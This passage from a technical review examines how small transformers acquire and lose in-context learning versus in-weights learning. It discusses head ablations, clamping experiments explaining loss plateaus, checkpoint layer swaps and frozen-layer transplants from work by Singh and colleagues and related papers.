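The experimenters then did the reverse, keeping one head in the second layer and removing the other seven. Head 3 alone answered 98% of the training sequences correctly, missing 1,553 of the 78,400. Head 2 alone reached 75%. The better a head's attention separated the right label from the wrong one, the better it did by itself. Accuracy without Head 3 was also around 98%, so the seven weaker heads together did about as well as the strongest one. When the experimenters switched heads back on one at a time, from strongest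 to weakest, the loss fell with each addition.

Removing heads only one at a time would have suggested that seven of the eight had no function. But the weaker heads were already contributing before the strongest was removed. The heads of one layer work in parallel on the same input, and this network has no later layer that could react to the removal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore gives an incomplete account when it describes the weaker heads as taking the place of the strongest after its removal. This case differs from self-repair in language models, where later layers do change their output after a removal.

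### Separating where a head looks from what it copies

Removing a first-layer head can change both where a second-layer head attends and what it copies, because both depend on the residual stream. To separate the two effects, the experimenters ran the network twice on each sequence. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the first run uses the intact network and stores the second layer's attention patterns. The second run removes the chosen first-layer heads but restores the stored patterns. The second layer then attends to the same positions as in the first run, so any drop in accuracy comes from the values. A value-preserving ablation restores the values instead and lets the patterns change.

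| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer patterns preserved | Accuracy with second-layer values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Heads 1, 2 and 5 are the previous-token heads. Removing them does almost no harm as long as the second layer keeps its attention patterns, so they help the second layer find the right label. The other five heads contribute little to finding the label, but without them the second layer copies the wrong information. Part of the label's identity passes through first-layer heads in this network, rather than all of it coming directly from the label's own token as in the textbook induction circuit.

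Removing all eight first-layer heads with the patterns preserved left accuracy at 55%, compared with 34% after removing only five. The three previous-token heads therefore seem to make copying worse when the other five are absent. Singh and colleagues also saw accuracy rise in some tests when they removed a previous-token head, and they suggest that these heads sometimes interfere with the values. This would be a small case of two functions interfering with each other in a shared residual stream. But the network never trained with these heads removed, so the interference may be much weaker in the intact network.

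The connections between the layers were also redundant. With one head active in each layer, first-layer Head 2 worked with Heads 1, 2 and 3 in the second layer, Head 5 with Heads 1 and 3, and Head 1 with Head 3. The best pair reached 90% with the values preserved. Blocking a single previous-token head may therefore leave two others that do the same job.

### Extra heads make learning faster

Heads that a trained network doesn't need might still have been necessary during training. To find out, the experimenters trained the network from the same initial weights eight times, each time with a different head as the only active one in the second layer. Every version reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training sequences, but the loss dropped later than with all eight heads. When one other head was active alongside Head 3, the loss curve almost matched that of the network with all eight, so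 most of the benefit of extra heads came from the second one.

Head 3 was also the fastest learner when trained alone, which suggests a race between heads to reduce the loss. But the rest of the order doesn't fit a simple race, since Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads learn to correct the errors of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. On the sequences that Head 3 alone got wrong, Head 5 alone was right 56% of the time, compared with 65% on all sequences, so those sequences seem to be hard for every head. But when the researchers gave each head perfect attention, Head 3 made most of its remaining errors on two particular labels, which Heads 1 and 5 copied almost perfectly.

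Other networks show different amounts of redundancy. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that in small transformers trained to sort numbers, a layer in use needed all of its heads when it had up to three, while removable heads became more common with four or eight. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), all heads in a layer came to attend to the relevant tokens in a similar way on an associative-recall task. Because pruning usually happens after training, *Beyond Parallelism* (2025) suggests that extra heads may help a network learn even if they become redundant later. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), however, surplus heads keep adding noise to the output unless the attention function suppresses them, although earlier work on in-context learning for regression found them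 harmless in the long run.

The speed-up from extra heads may also level off. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) used only batch size and context length to predict when induction heads appear. Model size had no significant effect on the timing in language models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Even the smallest of these had sixteen heads, far more than in the single-head condition that slowed learning in the small network.

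These results give mixed evidence on whether strategies compete for heads. One head in the second layer is enough for ICL on 50 characters, so that layer had no shortage of heads, and a rival strategy could in principle have used the others. But all eight heads developed some induction behaviour during training, so whether a network has room for two strategies depends on what its heads are already doing as well as on how many it has. Because extra heads speed up ICL, adding them does not isolate the effect of a shortage. A network that also has to store thousands of associations may have less capacity to spare.

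### Why three interacting parts produce a plateau

To explain the sudden drop in the loss, Singh and colleagues used the three-vector model of a circuit that they later extended with a fourth vector for CIWL. Its loss is

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (a∗ᵢ b∗ⱼ c∗ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

where the starred vectors are again the targets.

The effect is easiest to see with single numbers in place of vectors, each with a target of 1. Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

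da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, a grows at only 0.01 per unit of time, because b and c are too small to pass on much of the error. Clamping c at 1 makes a grow ten times as fast. If b and c are both clamped at 1, the growth rate becomes 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, so a approaches the target exponentially, with no plateau.

With nothing clamped, a takes about 9.5 time units to reach 0.9, compared with 3.0 with c clamped and 2.2 with both clamped. With a starting value of 0.01 instead, the times are roughly 100, 5.3 and 2.3. Nearly all of the delay comes from the parts slowing each other down.

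Singh and colleagues also show why the start is so flat. When all three vectors are zero, the loss has zero slope in every direction. Moving all three a small step of size ε towards the target lowers the loss only in proportion to ε³. For a circuit of two parts the drop is proportional to ε², so circuits with more parts have longer plateaus.

The model suggests that researchers can separate a circuit into parts by clamping some of its computations during training and looking at the loss curve of the rest. If the loss still plateaus and then drops, the network is probably still learning at least two interacting parts. If the curve is a smooth exponential, the remaining computation behaves like a single part. This heuristic comes from a simple model, and a smooth curve doesn't prove that the remaining computation has no further structure.

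### The clamps in order

The experimenters divided the induction circuit into five steps: attending to the previous token; copying it forward; reading queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream; matching the query to a key; and copying the label to the output. They then clamped groups of steps in a network where Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer.

| Clamped | Still to learn | Loss curve |
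|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention of one head | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| All of the first layer's contribution | Query-key matching and label copying | Much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| The whole match operation | Label copying | Smooth exponential |
| Label copying | The first layer and query-key matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
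| The first layer and label copying | Query-key matching | Closer to an exponential |

The first clamp set one first-layer head to attend perfectly to the previous token. This made little difference, although many researchers treat that attention pattern as a sign that an induction circuit is forming. Clamping several heads this way also changed little, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. The experimenters suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying and could not do so when clamped, though they did not test this. Their explanation fits the ablation table, where five heads had that role. The suspected conflict is also the study's closest parallel to competition for components, although both jobs, attending to the previous token and helping with copying, belonged to ICL.

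Clamping the whole first layer took two passes. In the first pass, the second layer received "A A 0 B A" instead of "A 0 B 1 A", with each middle token replaced by the one before it. The query A then matched the position of the label 0, which now held an A. The experimenters stored the resulting attention patterns and applied them in a second pass, where the values came from the original sequence. This clamp makes the task slightly easier than a perfect first layer would, because the previous token and the current token no longer share one vector. The drop in the loss remained, so the second layer had to contain at least two interacting parts.

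To clamp the match, the experimenters gave Head 3 an attention weight of 1 on the correct label. This left only copying to learn, and the plateau disappeared. To clamp the copy instead, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output scores for those labels, so the network was right as soon as it attended more to the correct label. A short plateau remained, and it mostly vanished when they also clamped the first layer.

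They concluded from this that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop: attending to the previous token and copying it forward in the first layer, matching queries to keys in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two, and many researchers had assumed that the third was easy.

The evidence for the three subcircuits varies in strength. Copying gave a clean exponential and matching a nearly clean one, but no clamp left the first layer as the only part still learning. The first layer is included because of how much the other curves changed when it was supplied. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* calls the three subcircuits independent, but this is true only in the sense that each can learn without the others if something else does their work. In normal training, each depends on the progress of the other two.

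Theory gives the division some independent support. In a simplified two-layer transformer, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that three numbers account for the induction head, one each for previous-token attention, matching and copying. Training only these three reproduced the normal loss curve, except that the loss dropped slightly earlier. The paper proves that when the circuit starts from zero, copying emerges first, then matching, then previous-token attention. Copying emerges in time proportional to the number of pairs in the context, and the other two in time proportional to the square of that number.

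In this theory, the network learns to copy first because untrained attention averages over the whole context, which includes the correct label. Learning to output that average helps immediately. This matches the plateau in the small network, where both labels in the context get about equal weight. The theory may also explain why supplying previous-token attention had so little effect. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the current token and those before it, so in a context of only two pairs, half of the first label's attention already falls on the picture before it.

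The experimenters also varied the quality of the match they supplied, this time with the other heads active. Perfect attention in one head gave the exponential curve. As they moved some of its attention to the wrong label, the curve gradually returned to the usual plateau and drop, because the network relied more on its other heads. But when the clamped head attended only to the wrong label, learning became exponential again, because the network now copied both labels from the context and subtracted the wrong one. This circuit did not arise naturally with five labels, so the clamp had made available a solution that ordinary training would not have found. Any experiment that forces part of a network into an unusual state could do the same.

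### More classes slow the match, more labels slow the copy

The experimenters next used the subcircuits to explain why the loss dropped later when the data had more classes or more labels. The delays from these two changes look alike in an ordinary training curve.

Clamping parts of the network separated the effects of adding classes and adding labels. When the network had only matching left to learn, more classes slowed learning but more labels did not. The reverse was true when it had only copying left to learn. More classes require more precise matching because the network has to tell more pictures apart, and more labels require more precise copying because there are more possible answers. When the network learned matching and copying together, both changes slowed learning, so their separate effects were no longer visible.

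These results held across most of the five initialisations tested, though in some runs 15 labels were learned as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. Aoyama and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to matter, but their formula has no term for it, so the formula's success does not test the idea.

More classes make the match harder to learn, yet Chan and colleagues had found that they favour ICL over IWL, presumably because they slow memorisation even more. Which strategy appears first would then depend on how a change in the data affects the slowest parts of both circuits, and a clamping study of ICL alone covers only one of them.

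### Clamping compared with measurements on saved checkpoints

Researchers can study training with less compute than clamping requires by saving the network at intervals and measuring some property of each copy, called a progress measure. The measurement can involve an intervention, such as removing a head from every checkpoint, but the results still only describe networks that trained normally.

In the three-number model, a hardly changes during normal training while b and c are small, and then it rises quickly along with them. Setting b and c to 1 in every saved checkpoint and measuring the loss doesn't remove this plateau, because a still has the value it reached while b and c were slowing its growth. Clamping both at 1 from the start of training lets a grow smoothly.

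Singh and colleagues found the same contrast in the transformer. They took checkpoints from a normal run, gave each a perfect induction attention pattern, and measured the loss. The losses correctly indicated that copying develops earlier than the rest of the circuit, but copying still seemed to appear suddenly, whereas it developed smoothly in the clamped run.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that removing an induction head from a finished network shows that the behaviour needs the head at that moment, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. As an example of a stronger test, it cites an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture, building the previous-token head's function into the attention computation so that an induction circuit could form within a single layer. Like a clamp, this change supplies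 one part of the circuit and leaves the rest to training.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds that the set of induction heads changes considerably during training in three larger language models, each with about a billion parameters. In one of them, the two heads with the strongest induction attention when induction heads formed had lost nearly all of it by the end of training. A researcher who starts with the final heads and traces them back through the checkpoints would miss the heads that first performed induction.

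In an experiment similar to clamping but done with weights, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) set some of a transformer's weights to their final trained values and then trained the rest. The plateau disappeared when the preset weights were the ones that determine attention, but remained when they were the MLP or embedding weights. This agrees with the result from the small network, where supplying the complete match also removed the plateau.

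Clamping measures how fast a part learns when the others are perfect from the first update, which never happens in a normal run. The result shows which parts depend on each other, but not, by itself, how fast a part develops in a normal run. Clamping also requires access to the training process, whereas progress measures need only saved checkpoints. Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration, though clamped networks may need far fewer iterations.

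### Why frozen weights can mislead

The simplest way to supply a finished first layer is to take one from a trained network and freeze it. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that the outcome depended on which network the layer came from.

Three networks trained from different random seeds, which determine the initial weights, each developed induction circuits and several previous-token heads. The experimenters then trained a new network from the first seed three times, each time with a frozen first layer taken from a different one of the three trained networks. The second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed, even though all three first layers did the same job.

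This happens because a previous-token head can write the copied item into many different directions of the residual stream, and any of them will work if the second layer reads from the same directions. The initial weights influence which directions the network comes to use, so a second layer that starts from the same seed is already partly suited to them, while one from a different seed has to learn where to read. The three-number model has a simple version of this problem. The values (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) give the same product, but combining a from the second solution with b from the first gives a product with the wrong sign.

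*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) demonstrates the mismatch more directly in small two-layer transformers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activations as combinations of learned directions. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's internal activations with larger errors than if it had always output the average activation. Applying a single rotation to the activations throughout the network restored almost all of the autoencoder's accuracy, so the two networks held much the same information in different coordinates.

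Given enough training, a recipient network can adapt to a transplanted part that uses different coordinates. In image-recognition networks, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) froze the early blocks of one network and trained new upper layers on top. The new layers came to use coordinates much closer to the donor's, even with only two frozen blocks. A mismatch in coordinates is therefore most likely to mislead when an experiment measures how fast a network learns, as tests of competition usually do.

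How much the seed matters may also vary with the component and the training method. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) finds that attention heads differ considerably between training runs, especially in the middle layers, while the residual stream is much more stable. Weight decay made the heads more stable. The residual stream's stability doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about rotations, because two streams can hold similar information even if the weights that read one can't read the other.

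Singh and colleagues clamped activations, which let them specify exactly what the supplied part should do without importing one network's choice of directions. A transplanted second layer, by contrast, still uses the directions it learned in its donor. If the transplant slows learning, the strategies may be in conflict, or the layer may be reading and writing in the wrong directions for the recipient. Comparing donors from several seeds, including the recipient's own, helps to distinguish these explanations.

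### No rival strategy in the task

The clamping experiments explain how ICL forms, but several of their conditions make it unlikely to fade. The query picture is identical to its match in the context, a condition under which the 2025 study later found that ICL persists. More fundamentally, the labels are random, so in-weights learning has nothing to store.

At successive checkpoints, the experimenters cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output. Before the sudden drop, this raised the loss, so those heads were contributing something by themselves, perhaps through skip-trigrams. By the end of training, the cut had almost no effect. The induction circuit had apparently replaced a simple, partial strategy. But this measurement on checkpoints cannot show whether the circuit took over parts that the earlier strategy needed or just made that strategy's contribution unnecessary.

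To test whether ICL and CIWL compete, a clamping experiment needs labels that stay fixed throughout training, so that both strategies can reduce the loss. With random labels, CIWL could not form regardless of the heads' state, so clamping could not show whether it needs the same heads as ICL.

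## Swapping layers between checkpoints and transplanting a frozen layer

In their 2025 study, where the labels stayed fixed, Singh and colleagues intervened on one layer of a two-layer network at a time. In one experiment, they combined layers from different checkpoints of the same training run. In the other, they copied a layer from a previously trained network into a new one and kept it frozen. Interpreting either experiment requires knowing what each layer does once CIWL has replaced ICL.

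### How the finished network finds the label

At the end of training, all eight heads in the second layer attend from the query picture to the label paired with the query's class during training, regardless of which picture is next to that label. On average, the correct label gets about 80% of the attention.

To check that the heads also copy this label to the output, the experimenters left one head active at a time and set by hand how it divided its attention between the two labels. On 5,000 CIWL sequences, accuracy rose almost exactly in step with the attention on the correct label, so each head copies whatever label it attends to.

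The heads do not work separately, though. Their attention patterns are the same on average, but two heads can attend quite differently on a single sequence. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it was the only active head in the layer, but often made the network worse when all eight were active. In the 2024 network, which had only 50 characters to tell apart, the heads' contributions had added up. Singh and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the heads now store their associations in overlapping form. If they are right, the results of moving a single head between networks would be hard to interpret, so moving the whole layer is the safer experiment.

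Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowers accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7% to 98.5%, but removing the heads altogether lowers it severely, so the first layer must contribute mainly through the second. To find out how, the experimenters removed the first layer's contribution from one of the second layer's inputs (values, keys or queries) and kept the other two as they were in the intact network.

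| First-layer contribution removed from | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| The values | 59.3% |
| The keys | 57.5% |
| The queries | 95.4% |

Chance is 50%, so removing the contribution to either the values or the keys destroys most of the ability. The second layer computes the relevant keys and values at the label positions and the query at the position of the final picture. So in CIWL the first layer mainly changes the label vectors, while the query picture's vector can reach the second layer almost unchanged.

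This is odd because a one-layer network learns CIWL just as well. The ablations measure what the finished network depends on, and a network can come to depend on a step that the task doesn't require. Induction circuits also use the first layer to change the keys and values of the second. This similarity led Singh and colleagues to ask whether the two strategies shared parts.

### Joining halves from two moments of training

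For the checkpoint swaps, the experimenters split the network into a first half, containing the input embedding and first layer, and a second half, containing the second layer and unembedding. They joined the first half from one checkpoint to the second half from another, then ran the hybrid on the tests without further training.

One series of hybrids combined the first half of each checkpoint with the second half of the network from the end of training. Apart from the flat stretch at the start of training, these hybrids scored almost the same as the original checkpoints on every test. ICL still rose, peaked and faded at the usual times, even though the transplanted half came from a network that no longer used ICL.

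In the other series, they joined the first half from a chosen checkpoint to second halves from later checkpoints. The scores stayed roughly where they had been at the chosen checkpoint. So once the second layer has formed, the strategy a hybrid uses depends on how long its first half had trained and hardly at all on how long its second half had.

The attention patterns are consistent with this result. While ICL is strong, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the picture before it, but later they attend from each label to itself. Removing first-layer Heads 1, 4 and 7 from checkpoints taken between roughly 3 and 15 million training sequences reduced the ICL score to chance. As the first-layer heads change, the second-layer heads still attend to a label and copy it, but on Flip sequences they switch from the label that the context supports to the one that training supports.

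Singh and colleagues conclude that CIWL reuses the second layer of the induction circuit with little change, and that the first layer causes the transition. The swaps support this well in one direction, showing that the final checkpoint's second layer can still perform ICL when it receives the output of a first layer from an earlier checkpoint.

The other direction has less support. In every hybrid that Singh and colleagues describe, the first half comes from the same checkpoint as the second half or an earlier one. They do not describe joining a late first half to a second half from the peak of ICL, which would test whether CIWL can work with the second layer as it was at that point. If the second layer learned something late in training that helps only in combination with a late first layer, none of the reported hybrids would reveal it, because an early first layer could not use it. This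 may not be likely, but the claim that the second layer still supports ICL is weaker than the claim that it stopped changing in any way that matters.

The halves are also coarse. The first contains the learned position encodings and the vectors that represent the labels, as well as eight attention heads, so a change in the label vectors would look the same in these swaps as a change in the heads. The attention patterns suggest that the change is in the heads, but the swaps alone cannot establish this.

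*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a finer swap in language models, in which a single attention head in early checkpoints receives the weights of the same head from a mature checkpoint. The early models had favoured the wrong answer, but they favoured the right one after the swap. The recovery was incomplete and varied with model size, so the paper treats the head as sufficient for only part of the mature computation. Swapping the heads in the first layer of the Omniglot network one at a time would show how many of them take part in the change. The suspected overlap is in the second layer, so it may be less of an obstacle for these swaps.

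In his doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, Singh (2025) classes the swaps as progress measures, the kind of evidence that his clamping study had shown to be misleading about how parts develop. He considers them adequate here because they are only meant to show what the two layers do in a normal run. He relies on the transplants for claims about what causes ICL to form.

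### One matching operation for two strategies

Singh and colleagues offer an explanation, in a footnote, for how the same second layer can rely on the context at one time and on stored associations at another.

Suppose training has paired X with 24 and Y with 25. A Flip sequence then reads "X 25 Y 24 X", with label 25 at position 2 and label 24 at position 4. The second layer's only function is to find the label position whose vector contains something resembling the query picture and copy the label from there.

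When the network uses ICL, the first layer attends from position 2 to position 1 and adds information about the picture X to the vector of the label 25. The query X then matches position 2, and the network answers 25. When the network uses CIWL, position 4 attends to itself in the first layer. The layer uses the label 24 to produce a stand-in for the typical picture of class X and adds that to the label's vector. The query X then matches position 4, and the network answers 24. The second layer does the same thing in both cases. The only difference is that the picture information comes from the neighbouring picture in ICL and from memory in CIWL.

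This account fits the ablation results, in which the keys at the label positions depend heavily on the first layer and the query hardly does. It also implies that many of the stored associations are in the first half of the network, where the label 24 becomes linked to X. Singh and colleagues say they believe the stand-ins exist but that they are hard to verify directly. Attention heads can hold the same information in many rotated forms, and overlapping storage makes it even harder to read out.

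In his thesis, Singh relates this to the three subcircuits of the induction circuit found by clamping. ICL and CIWL share two of them, matching and copying in the second layer. They differ in the third, where ICL needs the first layer to attend to the previous token.

If the account is correct, competition for components is most plausible in the first layer. At the label positions, its heads mostly attend either to the picture before the label or to the label itself, so more of one strategy within a single head means less of the other.

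But the layer has eight heads, and only three of them seemed to matter for ICL at its peak. Some heads could have kept attending to the previous token while others attended to the label, and the layer did support both strategies for millions of sequences. The swaps show that the first layer's function changed, but not that it had to change. It could also have changed because ICL was no longer worth maintaining.

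### A network that stalls without a borrowed layer

Reuse of the second layer also suggested why ICL appears at all, even though the network ends up without it. Perhaps the training signal for CIWL also helps build the second layer that ICL needs. If so, ICL should form less readily when CIWL is impossible.

To test this, Singh and colleagues assigned the labels at random in every sequence, keeping the 12,800 classes and 20 pictures per class. In this "ICL-only" data, the context always contains the answer, but the classes have no fixed labels to memorize. When a network was trained from scratch on this data, its loss stayed on a long plateau. Singh and colleagues mark this plateau in their conference slides as log 2, the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. The same kind of network had acquired ICL quickly on the standard data, where both strategies work.

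They then repeated the ICL-only run, but transplanted the second half of the network from the end of the standard run and kept it frozen while the embedding and first layer trained from scratch. ICL now emerged rapidly, although the transplanted weights came from a network that used CIWL.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the strategies can share a component. A checkpoint swap combines layers that were trained together, whereas here a new first layer had to learn to work with a frozen second layer. The result also does not depend on competition through the loss, because stored associations cannot reduce the loss on this data.

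The comparison between the two unaided runs is less conclusive. Fixed labels make CIWL possible, but they also make the answers more predictable and could speed up learning in other ways. The conclusion that CIWL helps ICL therefore depends mainly on the transplants.

The abstract of the published version states this conclusion too strongly if read as a general claim. Singh and colleagues write there that ICL can emerge quickly in their setup only because CIWL is slowly developing alongside it. Yet ICL formed without any competing strategy in their own 2024 experiments, which also used random labels but had only 50 characters and five labels. The clamping experiments had shown that more classes slow down matching and more labels slow down copying, and the ICL-only data has 12,800 of each. CIWL may be needed only when ICL is hard to learn by itself.

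### Donors that never used ICL

The checkpoint that supplied the frozen second layer had used ICL earlier in training. That layer might have worked for ICL because ICL had helped to shape it, not because CIWL needs the same layer. Singh and colleagues recognised this problem and designed a stricter test.

They trained another network only on sequences like those of the CIWL test. The context always contains the correct label but no picture from the query's class, so ICL is useless from the first update. They saved checkpoints during training, transplanted the second half of each checkpoint into a new network, froze that half, and trained the rest on ICL-only data.

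ICL emerged only when the transplanted second half came from a checkpoint between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into the CIWL-only run, or roughly 306,000 to 984,000 updates. The experimenters found these limits by binary search over checkpoints.

Early donors presumably failed because their second layers had not yet learned to match or copy. Singh and colleagues suggest that late donors failed because their second layers had become too specialised for CIWL, the only strategy their data rewarded. A layer that has to match pictures only with remembered stand-ins can adapt to those stand-ins and may then no longer recognise a real picture in the same place.

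In the first transplant, the second half from the end of the standard run worked even though CIWL had completely replaced ICL by then, whereas second halves from late in the CIWL-only run did not work. One difference is that the standard run had once used ICL, which suggests that the history Singh and colleagues wanted to rule out does matter. Early ICL may leave the second layer in a more general state that later training on the standard data doesn't undo. The standard data also kept supplying a matching picture in every context, which could have had a similar effect even without early ICL.

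The window therefore complicates the view that the strategies cooperate in the second layer and compete in the first. With a late CIWL-only donor, ICL failed even though it was the only way to reduce the error, so the frozen second layer itself must have prevented it, at least when the first layer was learning from scratch. Whether the strategies can share the second layer depends on how that layer was trained.

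In the standard run, ICL was present by about 3 million sequences, but a network trained on CIWL alone took more than three times as long to produce a second layer that could support ICL. So CIWL cannot have finished the second layer in the standard run before ICL started using it. More plausibly, both strategies shaped the layer at once, each improving it while the other could already use it. The transplants are consistent with this, but they test whether a frozen layer is already good enough when it is transplanted, whereas a layer in an ordinary run can keep improving.

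### What the donor supplies

A frozen second half can already match a query with a key, copy a label, and turn the copied label into a score for one of 12,800 outputs. According to the three-part model of the induction circuit, supplying any of the interacting parts should shorten the plateau. The speed-up might then have little to do with CIWL in particular, and any layer that copies labels might produce it.

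Two observations count against the simplest version of this objection. First, the network that stalled on ICL-only data had a loss of about log 2, which it could reach only by favouring the two labels in the context over the other 12,798. It had therefore learned some copying without a donor, but it lacked a way to choose between the two labels. Second, the late CIWL-only donors were of no use, although they came from a network that had spent longer learning to find and copy the right label. The decisive contribution is more likely to be a matching operation general enough to work on real pictures.

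That still leaves open whether the operation has to come from CIWL. Singh and colleagues report no donor trained on a third task, such as ICL with fewer characters, or copying a label that some other cue picks out. If such donors worked equally well, the transplants would show that ICL needs a good matching layer, which the clamping study had already made likely. They would be weaker evidence of a special relationship between ICL and CIWL. Transplanting the unembedding alone would also measure how much of the gain comes from knowing the outputs.

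Research on grokking has produced a comparable result with different tasks. A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gives correct answers to new ones. Researchers often study this in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports experiments in which parts of networks that had grokked a simple operation were frozen inside networks learning a harder one. A frozen embedding from a network that had grokked a + b sped up grokking on 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b, and a frozen transformer that had grokked multiplication sped it up on ab ± b. These harder expressions are difficult to grok from scratch when the network trains on only 30% of the possible examples.

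The paper attributes the speed-up to features that related operations share. This explanation doesn't require the two tasks to be rival solutions to the same problem. Similarly, a faster start in the Omniglot transplants shows that the donor contained something useful, but not that the donor's strategy normally supplies it during training.

A donor can also be useful without being good at its own task. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a classification problem with four relevant patterns. With 2,048 hidden neurons, it fitted the training data by the fifth epoch (pass through the data) and began to generalise at around the 80th. A tiny network with three neurons could represent only three of the four patterns, so its accuracy could not exceed 75%. The delay disappeared when the large network started from the representation the tiny one had learned.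 Xu and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of the problem and found similar effects in transformers on arithmetic tasks.

Unlike the Omniglot donors, this representation kept changing after the transfer, so the experiment does not test whether a part is usable without further changes. It is perhaps more relevant to the middle of the CIWL-only window, where a half-finished layer was also more useful than a finished one. In both cases, the donor's score on its own task poorly predicted how useful it would be in another network.

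### Shared starting weights and single runs

The clamping study found that a frozen first layer helps much more when it comes from the recipient's own seed, because layers from other seeds use different directions in the residual stream. Singh explains in his thesis that, to avoid this mismatch, he gave the donors from the CIWL-only run the same initial weights as the networks that received their layers. He does not say whether the donor from the standard run also shared its recipients' initial weights.

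With a shared start, different seeds cannot explain why some CIWL-only donors fail, but mismatched directions still could. The donor moves further from the common starting point as it trains, while each recipient's first layer begins there. A late donor might then fail because its layer reads from directions that a new first layer has trouble finding, so the window would close even if the donor's layer had not specialised for CIWL. The standard-run donor succeeded despite coming from the end of a long run, which makes this explanation less plausible, though the argument would be stronger if the two donors were known to have started from the same weights.

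Xu and colleagues placed a trainable matrix between the small network's representation and the large network, so that the large network could learn to translate what it received. The same method could help explain why a late CIWL-only layer fails. If the layer started to work with such a matrix added, its directions had been the problem. If it still failed, specialisation would be the better explanation. The matrix would have to be restricted, perhaps to rotations, because a more flexible one might learn part of the task itself.

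*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes networks that combine the magnitude of the weights from one run with their direction from a run with a different seed, and then continue training. Their time to grokking was only weakly related to that of the run that supplied the magnitudes, and no single group of layers accounted for the effect. This intervention is very different from moving a layer, but the result is a reason to be careful about attributing a change in learning speed to one component.

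Singh and colleagues repeated the standard run with several seeds, but they report no such repetition for the checkpoint swaps or the transplants, so it is unknown how much those results would vary between runs. The broad finding that some CIWL-only donors help and others do not is probably more reliable than the figures of 9.8 and 31.5 million. The timing of ICL in the standard run varies somewhat with the initial weights, so the edges of the window may vary too. Binary search also finds only one edge between a success and a failure, so it would miss a second window elsewhere in the run.

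### Giving ICL a chance after CIWL has formed

In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues took whole networks, instead of frozen halves, from different checkpoints of the CIWL-only run. They continued training all the weights on the standard bursty data, where ICL and CIWL both work.

Networks from early in the CIWL-only run developed ICL and then lost it, much like a network trained on bursty data from the beginning. In networks from later in the run, CIWL persisted and ICL never emerged. Singh and colleagues conclude that ICL appears in the standard run only because CIWL forms so slowly. This could also explain why ICL fails to appear with few classes and few pictures per class, since CIWL may then form too quickly. Chan and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off in their larger networks.

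This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only speed matters. If each strategy developed at its own pace without influencing the other, ICL should have formed after the switch to bursty data, even with CIWL already present. Something about the finished CIWL circuit prevented ICL from forming, at least during the runs.

The experiment does not identify what that something was. A network that has learned CIWL well already answers most bursty sequences correctly, so little error is left for learning ICL. Nguyen and Reddy's additive model predicts this outcome even for two strategies that share no components. Competition for shared components would also produce it, because the first-layer heads already attend to the labels themselves and would have to stop doing so.

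Unlike the continued runs, the transplants removed competition through the loss by using ICL-only data, and the late second halves still prevented ICL. This makes a physical incompatibility between the strategies more credible, though in the layer where Singh and colleagues mainly see cooperation. It doesn't show that incompatibility was the main obstacle in the continued runs, where the second layer was free to adapt. A better test would be to continue training the late checkpoints on ICL-only data with every weight trainable. Stored associations would no longer reduce the error, so if ICL then formed quickly, the low error on bursty data had probably been holding it back. If ICL formed more slowly than in a new network, the cause would be the state of the components.

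### Cooperation and competition in the same network

Singh and colleagues call the relationship between ICL and CIWL "strategy coopetition", a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate. They argue that ICL appears temporarily when it reduces the loss, it lies close to the network's path to CIWL, and CIWL develops slowly enough to leave time for it. They built the same structure into their shared-vector model.

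The evidence for the conditions is uneven. The first holds by construction, since every bursty sequence contains a matching picture. The continued runs support the third. The second depends on the swaps and transplants, and its best support comes from the donors taken from the middle of the CIWL-only run, because they formed without ICL. "Close to the path" fairly describes a layer that becomes useful for ICL at 9.8 million sequences and stops being useful after 31.5 million. But this is the path of a network trained on CIWL alone. The standard run followed a different path, in which ICL appeared earlier and the second layer stayed usable to the end.

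They also use "backwards hysteresis" to mean that a later strategy can influence an earlier one. This is possible because training on fixed labels favours CIWL from the first update, long before CIWL controls the output, and the same updates can improve a second layer that ICL can use sooner.

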